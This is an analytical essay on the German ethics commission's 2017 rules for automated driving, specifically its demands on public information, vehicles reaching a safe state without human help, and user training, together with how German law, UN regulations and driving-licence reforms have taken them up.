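# The Di Fabio commission on public information, user training and safe states in automated driving

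## The commission, its three demands and its reasons

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving was a panel of fourteen experts that advised the federal government on self-driving vehicles in 2016 and 2017. Alexander Dobrindt, then minister of transport and digital infrastructure, appointed the panel, and Udo Di Fabio, a law professor in Bonn and former judge at the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. In automated driving, a technical system does part or all of the driver's work. Connected vehicles also exchange data with one another, with the road or with central servers. The ministry (BMVI in German) published the commission's conclusions in June 2017 as 20 rules followed by about eighteen pages of discussion. The English version is *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

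The best-known rules concern accidents that a vehicle can no longer avoid. The vehicle must spare people before property, and it must not choose between people by age or sex. Three other rules set practical tasks: informing the public (rule 12), bringing a vehicle to safety without human help (rule 19), and teaching people to use automated systems and testing them on it (rule 20). These three drew little notice at the time, and the trade magazine Traffic Technology Today did not include any of them in its list of the report's key points.

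### Members and method

Three of the fourteen members were law professors: Di Fabio, the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, and the internet and security lawyer Dirk Heckmann. Another member, Kay Nehm, a former federal public prosecutor, presided over the Conference of German Transport Lawyers. Matthias Lutz-Bachmann and Christoph Lütge came from philosophy and ethics, Armin Grunwald from technology assessment, the study of what new technologies do to society, and Manfred Broy and Henning Kagermann from computing and engineering bodies. Two members came from the car industry, Renata Jungo Brüngger, the Daimler board member for integrity and legal affairs, and Ulrich Eichhorn, Volkswagen's head of research and development. The presidents of the automobile club ADAC and of the federation of consumer organisations also sat on the commission, as did Anton Losinger, an auxiliary bishop of Augsburg.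 No driving instructor or driving examiner was a member, which is relevant to rule 20.

The commission first met on 30 September 2016. It held five plenary meetings at the ministry in Berlin and split the work among five groups:

- unavoidable harm, under Hilgendorf
- data, under Heckmann
- the interaction of people and machines, under Grunwald
- ethical questions beyond road traffic, under Lutz-Bachmann
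- responsibility for software and infrastructure, under Kagermann

In January 2017 the members questioned outside experts, including a managing director of the German car industry's association, who spoke mainly on human-machine interaction. On another day they rode in experimental vehicles from several manufacturers.

In Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016), a collection of expert statements for journalists, Grunwald had already acknowledged that extreme situations fascinated the public but argued that the real ethical problem lay in normal traffic, which then killed about 3,500 people a year in Germany. On that view, the rules about handovers and training deserve at least as much attention as the better-known ones about whom a car may hit.

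### Approval and the levels of automation

Before a manufacturer sells a new vehicle model, an authority certifies that the model meets the technical rules. The name for this is type approval. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the 20 rules on 20 June 2017, and acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), a notice from the engineering academy that Kagermann headed, described them as conditions that automated vehicles should meet before authorities approve them for the road. Rule 2 makes approval depend on a "positive balance of risks", meaning that the system must promise less harm than human drivers cause. Rule 3 adds that driving systems need "official licensing and monitoring". ("Licensing" here means approving the system. It has nothing to do with driving licences.)

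The rules were not law. They also came too late to shape the first German statute on the subject, the amended Road Traffic Act, which took effect the next day, as Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017) pointed out.

Engineers classify driving automation by level. At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists a human driver. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver within set conditions, which the commission described by road type, speed range and surroundings. At Level 5, the system can drive anywhere without a human driver.

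The German names for these levels can mislead English readers. *Hochautomatisiert*, literally "highly automated", is Level 3, and the report's translators usually translated it as "conditionally automated". They used "highly automated" for *vollautomatisiert*, which is Level 4. But in rule 17 they translated *hochautomatisiert* as "highly automated", so an English reader can easily mistake a rule about Level 3 for a rule about Level 4.

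### What the three rules require

Rule 12 comes between a rule on product liability and one on the central control of traffic. It says the public is "entitled to be informed" about new technologies and their use in a "sufficiently differentiated manner". The German text uses *Aufklärung*, which covers explaining as well as informing. Under the rule, the commission's principles should also be turned into guidance for the use and programming of automated vehicles, as transparently as possible, and that guidance should be communicated in public and reviewed by a suitably qualified independent body. The rule does not name who must do any of this, so it is unclear against whom the public holds its entitlement.

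Under rule 19, the second-to-last of the commission's 20 rules, a vehicle in an emergency "must autonomously, i.e. without human assistance, enter into a 'safe condition'". The commission put "safe condition" in quotation marks but did not define it. It described a harmonised definition and harmonised handover routines as "desirable".

Under Rule 20, the proper use of automated systems in general "should form part of people's general digital education", and the handling of automated driving systems should be "taught in an appropriate manner during driving ...". In the passage on digital education, the German text includes the word *bereits* ("already"), which the English omits. This suggests that the commission wanted the learning to start before driving school. The commission did not specify how much teaching is appropriate or what a test should contain.

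The commission demands more strongly that a vehicle reach a safe condition, which it "must" do, than that users be taught, which only "should" happen. The strength of Rule 12 is harder to judge because the rule begins with an entitlement but then uses "should" for the guidance and its review.

Much of the purpose of these demands is clear from Rules 16 and 17. Rule 16 requires that people can tell a driverless system from one in which a driver keeps responsibility and can overrule the machine. Where there is a driver, it must be "clearly regulated and apparent" at any time who has control, and the vehicle should keep a record, especially of handovers. Rule 17 requires a design in which the need for an abrupt handover to the driver is "virtually obviated". It also requires systems to adapt to the way people communicate, rather than the reverse. In an interview with the Technical University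 of Munich, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Lütge said the commission did not want a system that suddenly hands over control "for whatever reason", and that it wanted a black box to document every journey.

Under rule 17, machines should adapt to people, which is in slight tension with the call for user training in rule 20. The two are compatible if training covers what good design cannot make unnecessary, such as knowing that a Level 3 car may require the driver to take over. The commission did not discuss how to decide what belongs in training, but rule 17 is a reason not to use driving lessons to make up for a confusing control panel.

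### The reasons, as far as they go

The commission discussed dilemmas and data at length, but its discussion has no separate chapter on rule 12 or rule 20. The discussion cites rule 12 by number only once and never cites rule 19 or rule 20 by number. Readers have to piece together the reasons for these three rules from passages written mostly for other purposes.

Rule 19 is the best supported of the three demands. Chapter 4 of the BMVI report, which covers vehicles in which a driver and a system share responsibility, gives roughly the following argument for it. It must always be clear who is driving, and the system must be able to hand control to the driver when it can no longer guarantee safe driving. But an abrupt handover would leave the driver with no benefit from Level 3 driving, presumably because a driver who may have to act at any instant can never stop watching the road. There must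 therefore be an adequate transition period. If an emergency leaves no time for one, the vehicle must keep control, "by way of exception", while it brings itself to safety.

This argument has merit, but it is narrower than rule 19. Chapter 4 lets the vehicle keep control only as an exception, and only if this preserves the greatest possible safety for the people inside and around it. Rule 19 has no such condition. The chapter is also about cars with a driver, while rule 19 covers all vehicles. The chapter gives no reason for driverless vehicles, but an obvious one is that there is nobody to hand over to.

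In the chapter's English translation, the vehicle moves to a "minimal risk condition", a term used in the technical literature and, in its German form, in later German law. The German original uses *sicherer Fahrzeugzustand*, "safe vehicle state", which is close to the "safe condition" of rule 19. The apparent match with the later legal term comes from the translation, so it is no evidence that lawmakers took the term from the commission.

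The commission comes closest to giving a reason for rule 20 in chapter 7, which discusses the danger that people submit irreversibly to technical systems. It warned that under high automation people may no longer be able to act autonomously, because they have lost the skills they would need. It gave driving and medical operations as examples and cited "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The article's central irony is that automation takes over the routine work and leaves human operators the rare, difficult moments, for which they then lack practice.

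The worry is serious, but it only partly supports rule 20. The commission wrote that such skills "have to be constantly practised", and a course and a test at the start of a driving career do not provide constant practice. They can teach a learner what a system does and when the driver will need to take over, but this knowledge does not preserve the ability to steer out of trouble after months of being driven. Chapter 7 therefore suggests a need for refresher training, which rule 20 does not mention.

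The only reference to rule 12 is in chapter 10.2, on data, which says that transparency requires "fact-based awareness-building about the opportunities and risks of data use". The commission justified this by noting that manufacturers can access a vehicle and its data long after selling it, to install updates, monitor the product or keep customers loyal. It also wanted independent testing institutes and consumer groups to monitor the introduction of automated driving. These reasons support telling buyers about data, but they give much less support for telling pedestrians how a driverless bus behaves at a crossing, which rule 12 also seems to cover.

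The other place is an example in chapter 1.2. The commission wrote that electronically controlled lifts eliminated jobs and raised fears of failure when they arrived, but that the lift is now among the safest and most used means of mass transport. It concluded that scepticism about autonomous driving is normal and that nobody should dismiss it as naive criticism of technology. If doubts are reasonable, people who have them deserve a proper answer, and this may be the best argument for rule 12 in the report. The commission did not spell it out, and the example does not show that information calmed lift passengers, since decades of working lifts may have done so.

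### A focus on Levels 4 and 5

In chapter 1.1 the commission stated that its considerations "focus on Levels 4 and 5". That focus suits rule 19, since a vehicle with no one ready to take over must be able to bring itself to safety. It suits the rules about people less well, because the person who reads a newspaper at speed and must then drive again within seconds is in a Level 3 car. Level 5 has no handover. At Level 4 one may occur where the permitted stretch of road ends, but safety does not depend on it.

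So rules 16 and 17, and the half of rule 20 about driving schools, matter most at Level 3, which the commission said was not its focus. Chapter 4 and the German wording of rule 17 show that it did not ignore Level 3. But its stated focus may help explain why it wrote so little about training, because someone who pictures a future of Level 4 and 5 vehicles will see driver training as a problem of the transition.

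### First reactions and the government's plan

Engineers were divided over the report. In Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017), Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering in Darmstadt, said that other groups had already set out many of the rules as rather abstract goals or wishes, and that much work remained to reach them. He also thought rules 15 to 20 were a matter for people with different expertise. Winner had been a sceptic from the start and sat on the ministry's own scientific advisory board. In the same collection, Karsten Lemmer of the German Aerospace Center called the report a very good framework for legal and social debate but conceded that it could not give final answers. Raúl Rojas of the Free University of Berlin thought it was well timed.

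The criticism that the rules are too abstract is weaker than it would be for an engineering standard, because they were written for legislators. Di Fabio, in a statement carried by Traffic Technology Today, described them as "initial guidelines for policymakers and lawmakers", and rules 12 and 19 call for the more detailed guidance and definitions that they lack. Rule 20 is not especially abstract, since anyone can look up whether a driving test covers automated systems. Winner's complaint applies most strongly to rule 19. Without a definition of a safe condition, a manufacturer whose car stops in a motorway lane and one whose car pulls onto the hard shoulder could both claim to have complied.

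The federal cabinet adopted an action plan on 23 August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017). The version that the federal government sent to parliament opens with a summary of the commission's findings that includes all three demands, with two small changes (Bundesregierung, 2017). The sentence on driving tuition still mentions teaching but omits testing. The commission had also written of an entitlement to information, whereas the government presented information as a way to achieve the "necessary" social acceptance of automated driving. If acceptance is the aim, a citizen who understands the technology but still rejects it counts as a failure, even though that citizen has received what rule 12 promises.

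Seven measures follow the summary. One is to strengthen public dialogue and provide comprehensive information about the technology, its safety requirements and the conditions for its use. Another is to continue work on international standards, which could include a common definition of a safe condition, though the plan does not mention one. The others cover traffic law, data protection, safety requirements and a catalogue of test scenarios, research on dilemmas, and binding rules for programming. None concerns driver training. The plan sets no deadlines or budgets and leaves out the independent review of guidance that rule 12 calls for.

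In 2018 Steffen Bilger, a parliamentary state secretary at the transport ministry, wrote that the government would carry out the plan. Members of parliament later complained, in a question printed by the Bundestag, that nobody knew how the government had done so.

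## How a vehicle reaches a safe state without human help

Rule 19 requires the vehicle to reach a safe state without human help, but leaves the procedure to engineers and legislators. In a Level 3 car, the driving system first detects a fault, or detects that it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, such as a motorway with visible lane markings. It then issues a transition demand, a request that the person in the vehicle take back control, and keeps driving while it waits. Regulators call this person, who must be ready to respond, the fallback user. If nobody takes over, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stop. A Level 4 vehicle may have no fallback user, in which case the system begins the manoeuvre directly after detecting the problem.

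Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons why a privately used car might start this sequence. Some, such as a broken sensor, sudden ice, a lost radio link or a passenger who grabs the controls, arise while the car is within its permitted conditions. Others arise at the edge of those conditions, and a third group consists of events the designers did not consider. The cause matters because it limits what the car can still do. A car that has lost its side sensors may be able to brake but not change lanes, so it may be unable to reach the hard shoulder.

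Safety engineers were using the idea of a safe state before the commission gave it ethical weight in Rule 19. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, defined it in its first edition of 2011 as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. Classifications of driving automation also used the term "minimal risk condition" before 2017. For many parts of a car, the safe state is simply "off". A faulty cruise control can shut down because a driver is there to press the accelerator. But if a car is travelling at 130 km/h while its driver reads, its driving system can't safely switch off, because something must keep steering and braking until the car stops.

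### German law in 2017

The amendment of 16 June 2017 to the Road Traffic Act came too early to draw on the commission's report. The amendment's main provisions are in sections 1a and 1b of the Act, which is available in its May 2026 version as Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909).

Under section 1a, the driver must be able to override or switch off the system at any time. The system must detect when the driver needs to take the wheel and signal this with "sufficient time reserve", which the Act does not specify in seconds. Under section 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals or when obvious circumstances show that using the system is no longer proper.

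These sections do not expressly require the car to stop itself if the driver fails to react. Section 1a requires the driving function to comply with international rules or to hold a special EU approval for new technology, but in 2017 there were no international rules for Level 3. A UN working group had drafted an amendment to the steering rules under which a car would start a minimal risk manoeuvre four seconds after an unanswered demand, but the draft concerned systems that a driver supervises all the time.

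General law partly filled the gap. EU approval rules required manufacturers to keep the risk of injury to occupants and other road users as low as possible. Under German product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect. In a 2009 judgment on airbags, the Federal Court of Justice required manufacturers to use the safest designs that were technically possible and ready for series production.

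Since the 2017 amendment allows drivers to look away, a missed handover is a danger that automation creates. A manufacturer could therefore hardly justify selling a Level 3 car with no automatic fallback. The same reasoning affects how good the fallback must be. Without the automation, somebody would have been steering, so it is fairer to compare ordinary driving with automated driving and its fallback together, counting both the benefits and the remaining dangers. Comparing the fallback only with a car that nobody is steering would make almost any controlled stop look good enough.

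General law did not specify where the car should stop. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually more dangerous than stopping on the hard shoulder, but reaching the shoulder can mean crossing lanes of fast traffic, which is much harder for the system. As long as neither the law nor an established technical standard required stopping on the shoulder, a car that could stop only in its lane was not defective for that reason alone.

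### The 2021 definition

In 2021 parliament added rules for driverless vehicles in approved areas, which in practice means Level 4. Section 1d(4) of the Act defines the minimal risk condition as one in which the vehicle stops "in the safest possible place" and switches on its hazard lights, to give the greatest possible safety to its occupants, other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic. The vehicle may do this on its own or when prompted by the technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it.

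Section 1e lists the equipment that such a vehicle needs. It must be able to put itself into the minimal risk condition when:

- it could continue only by breaking traffic law
- the technical supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone
- it reaches the limits of the system or of its approved area, or a fault impairs its driving
- the supervisor or a passenger deactivates the driving function
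- the radio link breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to it

Two of these cases show that the Act requires vehicles to manage without human help. After deactivation, the equipment must still control the vehicle until it stops. A vehicle that loses contact with its supervisor cannot wait for instructions. Both provisions satisfy rule 19.

The supervisor plays a larger part in avoiding a long standstill and in dealing with one. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past it crosses a solid line. The vehicle must stop, propose a manoeuvre and send data about the scene, and the supervisor then decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. But once the vehicle has entered the minimal risk condition on its own, the supervisor must contact the occupants without delay and take any steps needed to keep traffic safe.

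The definition resembles rule 19, and its phrase about the greatest possible safety is even closer to chapter 4 of the commission's report. But lawmakers could equally have taken the idea from engineering standards or the UN drafts, and a duty to protect everyone on and around the road is not unusual in traffic law.

"The safest possible place" is also a relative standard. A car can meet it by stopping in a motorway lane if every other place within reach is less safe, but presumably not if it could have reached a hard shoulder. This improves on the commission's undefined "safe condition", but it applies only to vehicles with an autonomous driving function. The Act has no corresponding definition for Level 3 cars, which need a fallback just as much when the driver does not respond.

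### Ten seconds at Level 3

UN Regulation 157 sets the detailed rules for many Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe, adopted it in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h and later raised the limit to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a transition demand, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before it begins the minimum risk manoeuvre. After a severe failure it may begin at once. During the manoeuvre the system should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

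A car travelling at a constant speed *v* covers a distance of *v* × *t* during a notice period of *t* seconds. If it then brakes at a constant rate *a*, it needs a further *v*² / (2*a*) to stop.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | about 167 m | about 35 m | about 200 m |
| 130 km/h | about 361 m | about 163 m | about 525 m |

The higher speed is a little over twice the lower one, but the braking distance is almost five times as long because it grows with the square of the speed. At 130 km/h the whole sequence takes about 19 seconds, during which a system that has already recognised a problem must keep the car in its lane and avoid the traffic ahead. This kind of fallback works only if enough of the steering, brakes, sensors and power supply still work after the fault, so manufacturers need backups for them.

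Ten seconds' notice is a compromise, because a longer warning would help a driver who is slow to grasp the situation but would also leave a faulty system driving for longer. Regulation 157 includes both the transition period and the emergency fallback that the commission wanted, though the commission may or may not have influenced its drafters.

### The UN rules of 2026

Regulation 157 covers one type of system. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted two broader instruments, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, which cover Levels 3 to 5. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), there are two because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries that require type approval under a 1958 agreement, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea, and binds those that apply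 it. The Global Technical Regulation is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China.

The Global Technical Regulation does not automatically become national law. Before the vote, the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American vehicle safety agency, explained that each party should start a process to bring all or part of such a regulation into its own rules. A party that concludes it cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing.

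Despite the vote, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it will be considered adopted and enter into force six months after the notice, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties have objected by then. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter expected wait of roughly one month.

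Both instruments distinguish driving features with a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those without one (ADSF-2). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes how a system with an ADSF-1 feature must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If that person is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself into a "mitigated risk condition". An ADSF-2 feature has no fallback user, so its fallback cannot depend on a handover.

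"Mitigated risk condition" is the new UN term for what German law calls the minimal risk condition. The drafters were still revising the terminology in May 2026, when they proposed replacing a remaining "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to a list of working papers from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle regulation. The new term is weaker, because a vehicle can mitigate risk without reaching the least risky state available.

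In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group drafting the UN rules explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The European Commission proposed guidance encouraging manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose for testing the fallback response and how many they ran. The proposal dropped references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for setting the sample size.

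This flexibility makes sense for a rule that has to cover both a family car on a motorway and a driverless bus in a town centre. It also means two approval authorities could accept quite different evidence that a fallback works.

### When stopping is not enough

The UN rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it should do so or where it should end up. A working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposed guidance on this point. Under the proposal, the vehicle would be at a complete stop with the parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. Examples of acceptable end states were stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space. The danger to the people inside, and to anyone approaching from behind, differs greatly between stopping in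 the lane and driving to a parking space.

Engineers also distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state. Kröger and Brettin argue that a minimal risk condition is only the state with the least risk in a given situation, and is not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) draws on earlier work by Stolte and colleagues for the same distinction: a vehicle is not in a safe state if the remaining risk is above the level that society accepts, even if the vehicle could not have reduced it further.

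Pulling over after a collision can cause harm, even though the roadside is normally a better place to stop than the middle of a street. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. In November the company recalled the software of 950 vehicles to correct how they behaved after a collision.

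On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped at junctions for longer than usual and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. The company explained that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm what they see, and that a surge in these requests had caused delays. Waymo said it would update the software to take account of regional power cuts.

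Dozens of cars stopping at once can hold up a fire engine, even if one stationary car at a junction is only a nuisance. An approval process that examines one vehicle at a time can easily miss this danger, because it arises when many vehicles react to the same event. German law may have the same problem. Section 1e requires a driverless vehicle to stop when its radio link breaks, which is sensible for one vehicle, but a failure of the mobile network could stop a whole fleet. The UN rules partly address obstruction by prohibiting unreasonable disruption to traffic. Guidance proposed by Britain would also require the system to detect and respond to instructions from police and similar officials, such as an order to move out of the way.

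Reporting is weaker. Manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one. In April 2026 SAE, the engineering body behind the automation levels, noted in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that this duty does not extend to a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place. Nor does it cover conflicts with other traffic during the condition. The rules do not define an unsafe stop location at all. A collision would still be reportable as a collision, but a car that stops exactly as its makers intended and blocks an ambulance might not appear in this category. (Whether the public would ever see such reports is a separate matter.)

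Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or a human operator, confirm that the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions in the rules they examined for removing a vehicle from the road when its fault persists. They also doubt that a remote operator, who may be responsible for several vehicles and working from incomplete data, will always judge the situation correctly. The UN drafting group has listed remote assistance as a topic for future work.

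### How much of a common definition exists

The commission hoped for a harmonised definition, but so far there is broad agreement only that the vehicle should come to a standstill. In January 2020 the British standards body defined a minimal risk condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June, as BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records, it had changed this to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, which is close to SAE's wording. German law and the proposed UN guidance also expect the vehicle to stop.

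Standards and laws differ on how much risk may remain. SAE's definition requires only a reduction in crash risk, while German law requires the greatest possible safety and the safest possible place. The EU definition of a minimal risk manoeuvre equates a "safe condition" with a minimal risk condition, but Kröger and Brettin reject that. The UN drafters had not settled their guidance in spring 2026. One proposal was to postpone explaining the fallback requirement until the next phase of work, because the group had not fully explored how vehicles with and without a fallback user would differ.

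To close this gap, a common definition should state how a vehicle chooses among the stops still available to it, and how much risk to passengers and other traffic is too much. It should not prescribe one place to stop, because some roads have no shoulder, and requiring the roadside would have made no sense for the Cruise car with a person beneath it. Until such a definition exists, an approval authority can check that a vehicle stops by itself, but it has no shared standard for judging whether the place where it stops is safe enough.

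## Teaching and testing the people who use automated vehicles

At Level 3, a minimum risk manoeuvre normally begins because the person in the car has not responded. The teaching that rule 20 calls for could make this less common. It consists of digital education for everyone and driving lessons followed by a test, which are not equally easy to check.

It is hard to tell whether anyone has carried out the first part. The German states run the schools, so the federal transport ministry could not have ordered it. The states' education ministers had agreed a strategy for digital education in December 2016, half a year before the commission reported, so later lessons in digital skills are weak evidence that anyone acted on rule 20. Learning to distrust a chatbot's answer teaches pupils something useful about automation, but not what a car does when its driver ignores a warning. The second part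 is easier to check, because regulations set the content of driving lessons and tests.

### What a driver has to know

To use a Level 3 car properly, learners would need to be able to answer at least these questions:

- Which system is active? Slides from a driving instructors' conference, published by WKO (2024), the Austrian chamber of commerce, explain that with an assistance system the person is driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. An automated function can drive the car itself, but only in particular situations, and it will not start unless all its conditions are met.
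- What may the driver do in the meantime? Reading is compatible with staying alert enough to take over, but sleeping is not.
- What does a transition demand look, sound or feel like? The Road Traffic Act allows visual, acoustic, tactile and other signals, so the answer can differ from one model to the next.
- How long is there to respond? Usually at least ten seconds, but possibly less after a severe failure.
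- What does the car do if nobody responds? It brakes to a stop, possibly in its lane.
- When must the driver take over without being asked? This applies when obvious circumstances show that using the system is no longer proper.

Drivers can rely on the car least for the last question, because it matters most when the car has failed to detect a problem. The legal position is also easy to misunderstand. Under section 1a of the Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, a person who switches on the automated function still counts as the driver and may use the function only as intended. The system must alert the driver to any use that contradicts the manufacturer's system description. Drivers therefore need to know something about their particular model as well as automation in general, and a driving school can teach only the general part thoroughly.

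### Driving lessons and the test in Germany

The *Fünfzehnte Verordnung zur Änderung der Fahrerlaubnis-Verordnung und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesrat, 2021) added driver assistance to the rules for the practical driving test. The ministry made the change because more people were using such systems and some would soon be compulsory in new cars. Candidates may in principle use any equipment the manufacturer supplies, but if a system can continuously steer the car and control its speed in certain situations, the examiner decides whether the candidate may use it.

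This provision governs what candidates may use, but does not require anyone to demonstrate a handover. If the examiner rules the system out, a candidate can pass without ever having handled it. If the examiner allows it, the candidate will most likely show skill with a Level 2 system, since most cars cannot drive at Level 3.

Driving instructors' own training includes a unit on driver assistance and automated driving, so many of them could teach the subject if the driving test gave learners a reason to ask for it.

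The test will matter even more under the current licence reform. Parliament passed the first part in early November 2026, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, approved it on 20 November, according to the dpa-AFX report *Bundesrat billigt ersten Teil der Führerschein-Reform* (2026). *Führerschein-Reform* (Schebitz, 2026) gives July 2027 as the expected start for the changes to theory and testing. The transport ministry had proposed the detailed rules in June in a draft, *Verordnung zur Modernisierung der Fahrschulausbildung* (Bundesrat, 2026). The draft's start date was January 2027, six months earlier than now expected, so its details may change too.

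The draft contains the closest German counterpart to rule 20. Its aims for driver training include the willingness and ability to keep learning independently, "especially" about new traffic rules and about assisting and automated driving functions. This goes further than rule 20 in one respect, because it covers learning after the test.

But the draft gives this aim little support. Theory lessons must teach what the theory test requires, and the test covers the subjects listed in an annex to the EU driving-licence directive of 2006, in its version of May 2020. That list includes seat belts, head restraints and child seats under safety equipment, but it has no entry for automated driving. The ministry could still add questions on automation to the official catalogue, for instance under traffic rules, but the draft does not require it to.

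Under the draft, a first-time candidate for a car licence answers 30 questions worth one point each and may get three wrong, but a wrong answer to any question marked with an asterisk means failing. If one or two of the 30 questions concerned automation and had no asterisk, a candidate could get them wrong and still pass. A single asterisked question about responding to a transition demand would do more to meet rule 20 than several questions without an asterisk, and would take almost no effort to add.

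The draft also changes how theory is taught. Under the rules in force since June 2022, learners must normally attend theory lessons in person (Bundestag research paper, 2022). The draft lets them choose between a classroom, live online teaching, self-paced digital courses and any mixture of these. Self-paced material could suit this subject, since a short film can show a transition demand better than a lecture. It also means many learners will study little beyond what is on the test.

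Cost explains much of this. The ministry expects the draft to save citizens about €629 million and 5.5 million hours a year. It rejected OFSA II, a research-based alternative that includes a teaching unit on driver assistance and automated driving, because it would have kept costs the same or raised them. That concern is reasonable, since many people struggle to afford a licence. But the savings come mainly from digital theory teaching and fewer compulsory training drives, and neither is a reason to leave automation out of the test.

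The draft allows simulators in practical training if they can reproduce all driving tasks realistically, and no instructor has to be present. Simulators cannot entirely replace the required drives on country roads, on motorways and in the dark. A learner could safely practise a Level 3 handover in a simulator, even if the driving school owns no Level 3 car. The practical test for a car licence would be poorly suited to this exercise, because the draft guarantees only 25 minutes of actual driving.

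### The EU directive and existing drivers

EU law will require more from 26 November 2029, when member states must start applying Directive 2025/2205, the new driving-licence directive that replaces the one of 2006. When the European Parliament approved the directive in October 2025, it announced that driving tests would have to cover driver-assistance systems, along with blind spots, distraction by phones and the safe opening of car doors.

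The German draft already adopts parts of the directive, mainly on heavier electric vehicles, motorhomes and emergency vehicles, with effect from that date. Its theory test still depends on the older directive, so Germany will presumably have to revise the list of test subjects by late 2029, more than twelve years after the commission's report. A test that covers driver assistance would not necessarily cover Level 3, where the driver has different duties.

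None of this applies to people who already have a licence, and they make up most drivers. Germany does not require car drivers to take a new test when they renew their licence. Someone who passed in 1990 may buy and use a Level 3 car without any instruction. The new training ordinance would not apply even to most people who return to the licensing system, because the draft exempts those who get a licence back after losing or giving it up, and those who exchange certain foreign licences.

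The commission left a serious gap in rule 20 by tying practical instruction to driving tuition, which existing drivers have already completed. New technology usually reaches buyers of expensive new cars first, and few of them are learner drivers. General digital education would miss most of these buyers too if it takes place mainly in schools. A compulsory course for every existing driver would be disproportionate while few cars can drive at Level 3, but instruction when somebody first uses such a car would reach the right people at a much lower cost.

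### Professionals

German law is stricter about the people who run driverless vehicles. Under section 1f of the Road Traffic Act, the manufacturer must offer training to those involved in operating the vehicle. The training must explain how the vehicle works, especially its driving functions, and how the technical supervisor does the job. The supervisor's duties include approving manoeuvres, switching off the driving function when the vehicle signals the need, and interpreting the vehicle's reports about its own condition.

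Manufacturers only have to offer the course. The 2022 implementing regulation (AFGBV) partly makes up for this by requiring a technical supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and to have completed the manufacturer's training. The vehicle's owner must ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. The Federal Motor Transport Authority and the authority that approves the operating area may both ask the owner for the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications. They can therefore check whether this small group has been trained, although a certificate does not prove that a supervisor will judge a confusing traffic scene correctly.

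Sections 1a and 1b, which cover Level 3 cars, contain no such training duty. It is rather odd that a supervisor, who can rely on the vehicle to stop by itself, needs a technical qualification and a special course, while a private driver who may have ten seconds to take control at motorway speed needs only an ordinary licence. There are good reasons to require more of professionals, who may oversee several vehicles with passengers on board, but those reasons do not justify requiring no training of private drivers.

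### Users in the UN rules

WP.29, the UN vehicle forum, recognised the problem early. Its *Revised Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019) set out safety topics and divided work among its groups. The forum warned that automated vehicles would fail if they confused their users, according to *UNECE*, a notice from CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers.

"Consumer education and training" was among the topics, but in both February and March 2020 the American co-chair of the group drafting functional requirements reported that no group had yet been assigned to it. Maintenance and inspection, crashworthiness and the behaviour of vehicles after a crash were also unassigned, according to the session reports reproduced with WP.29's *Common Functional Performance Requirements for Automated Driving Systems and ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2020).

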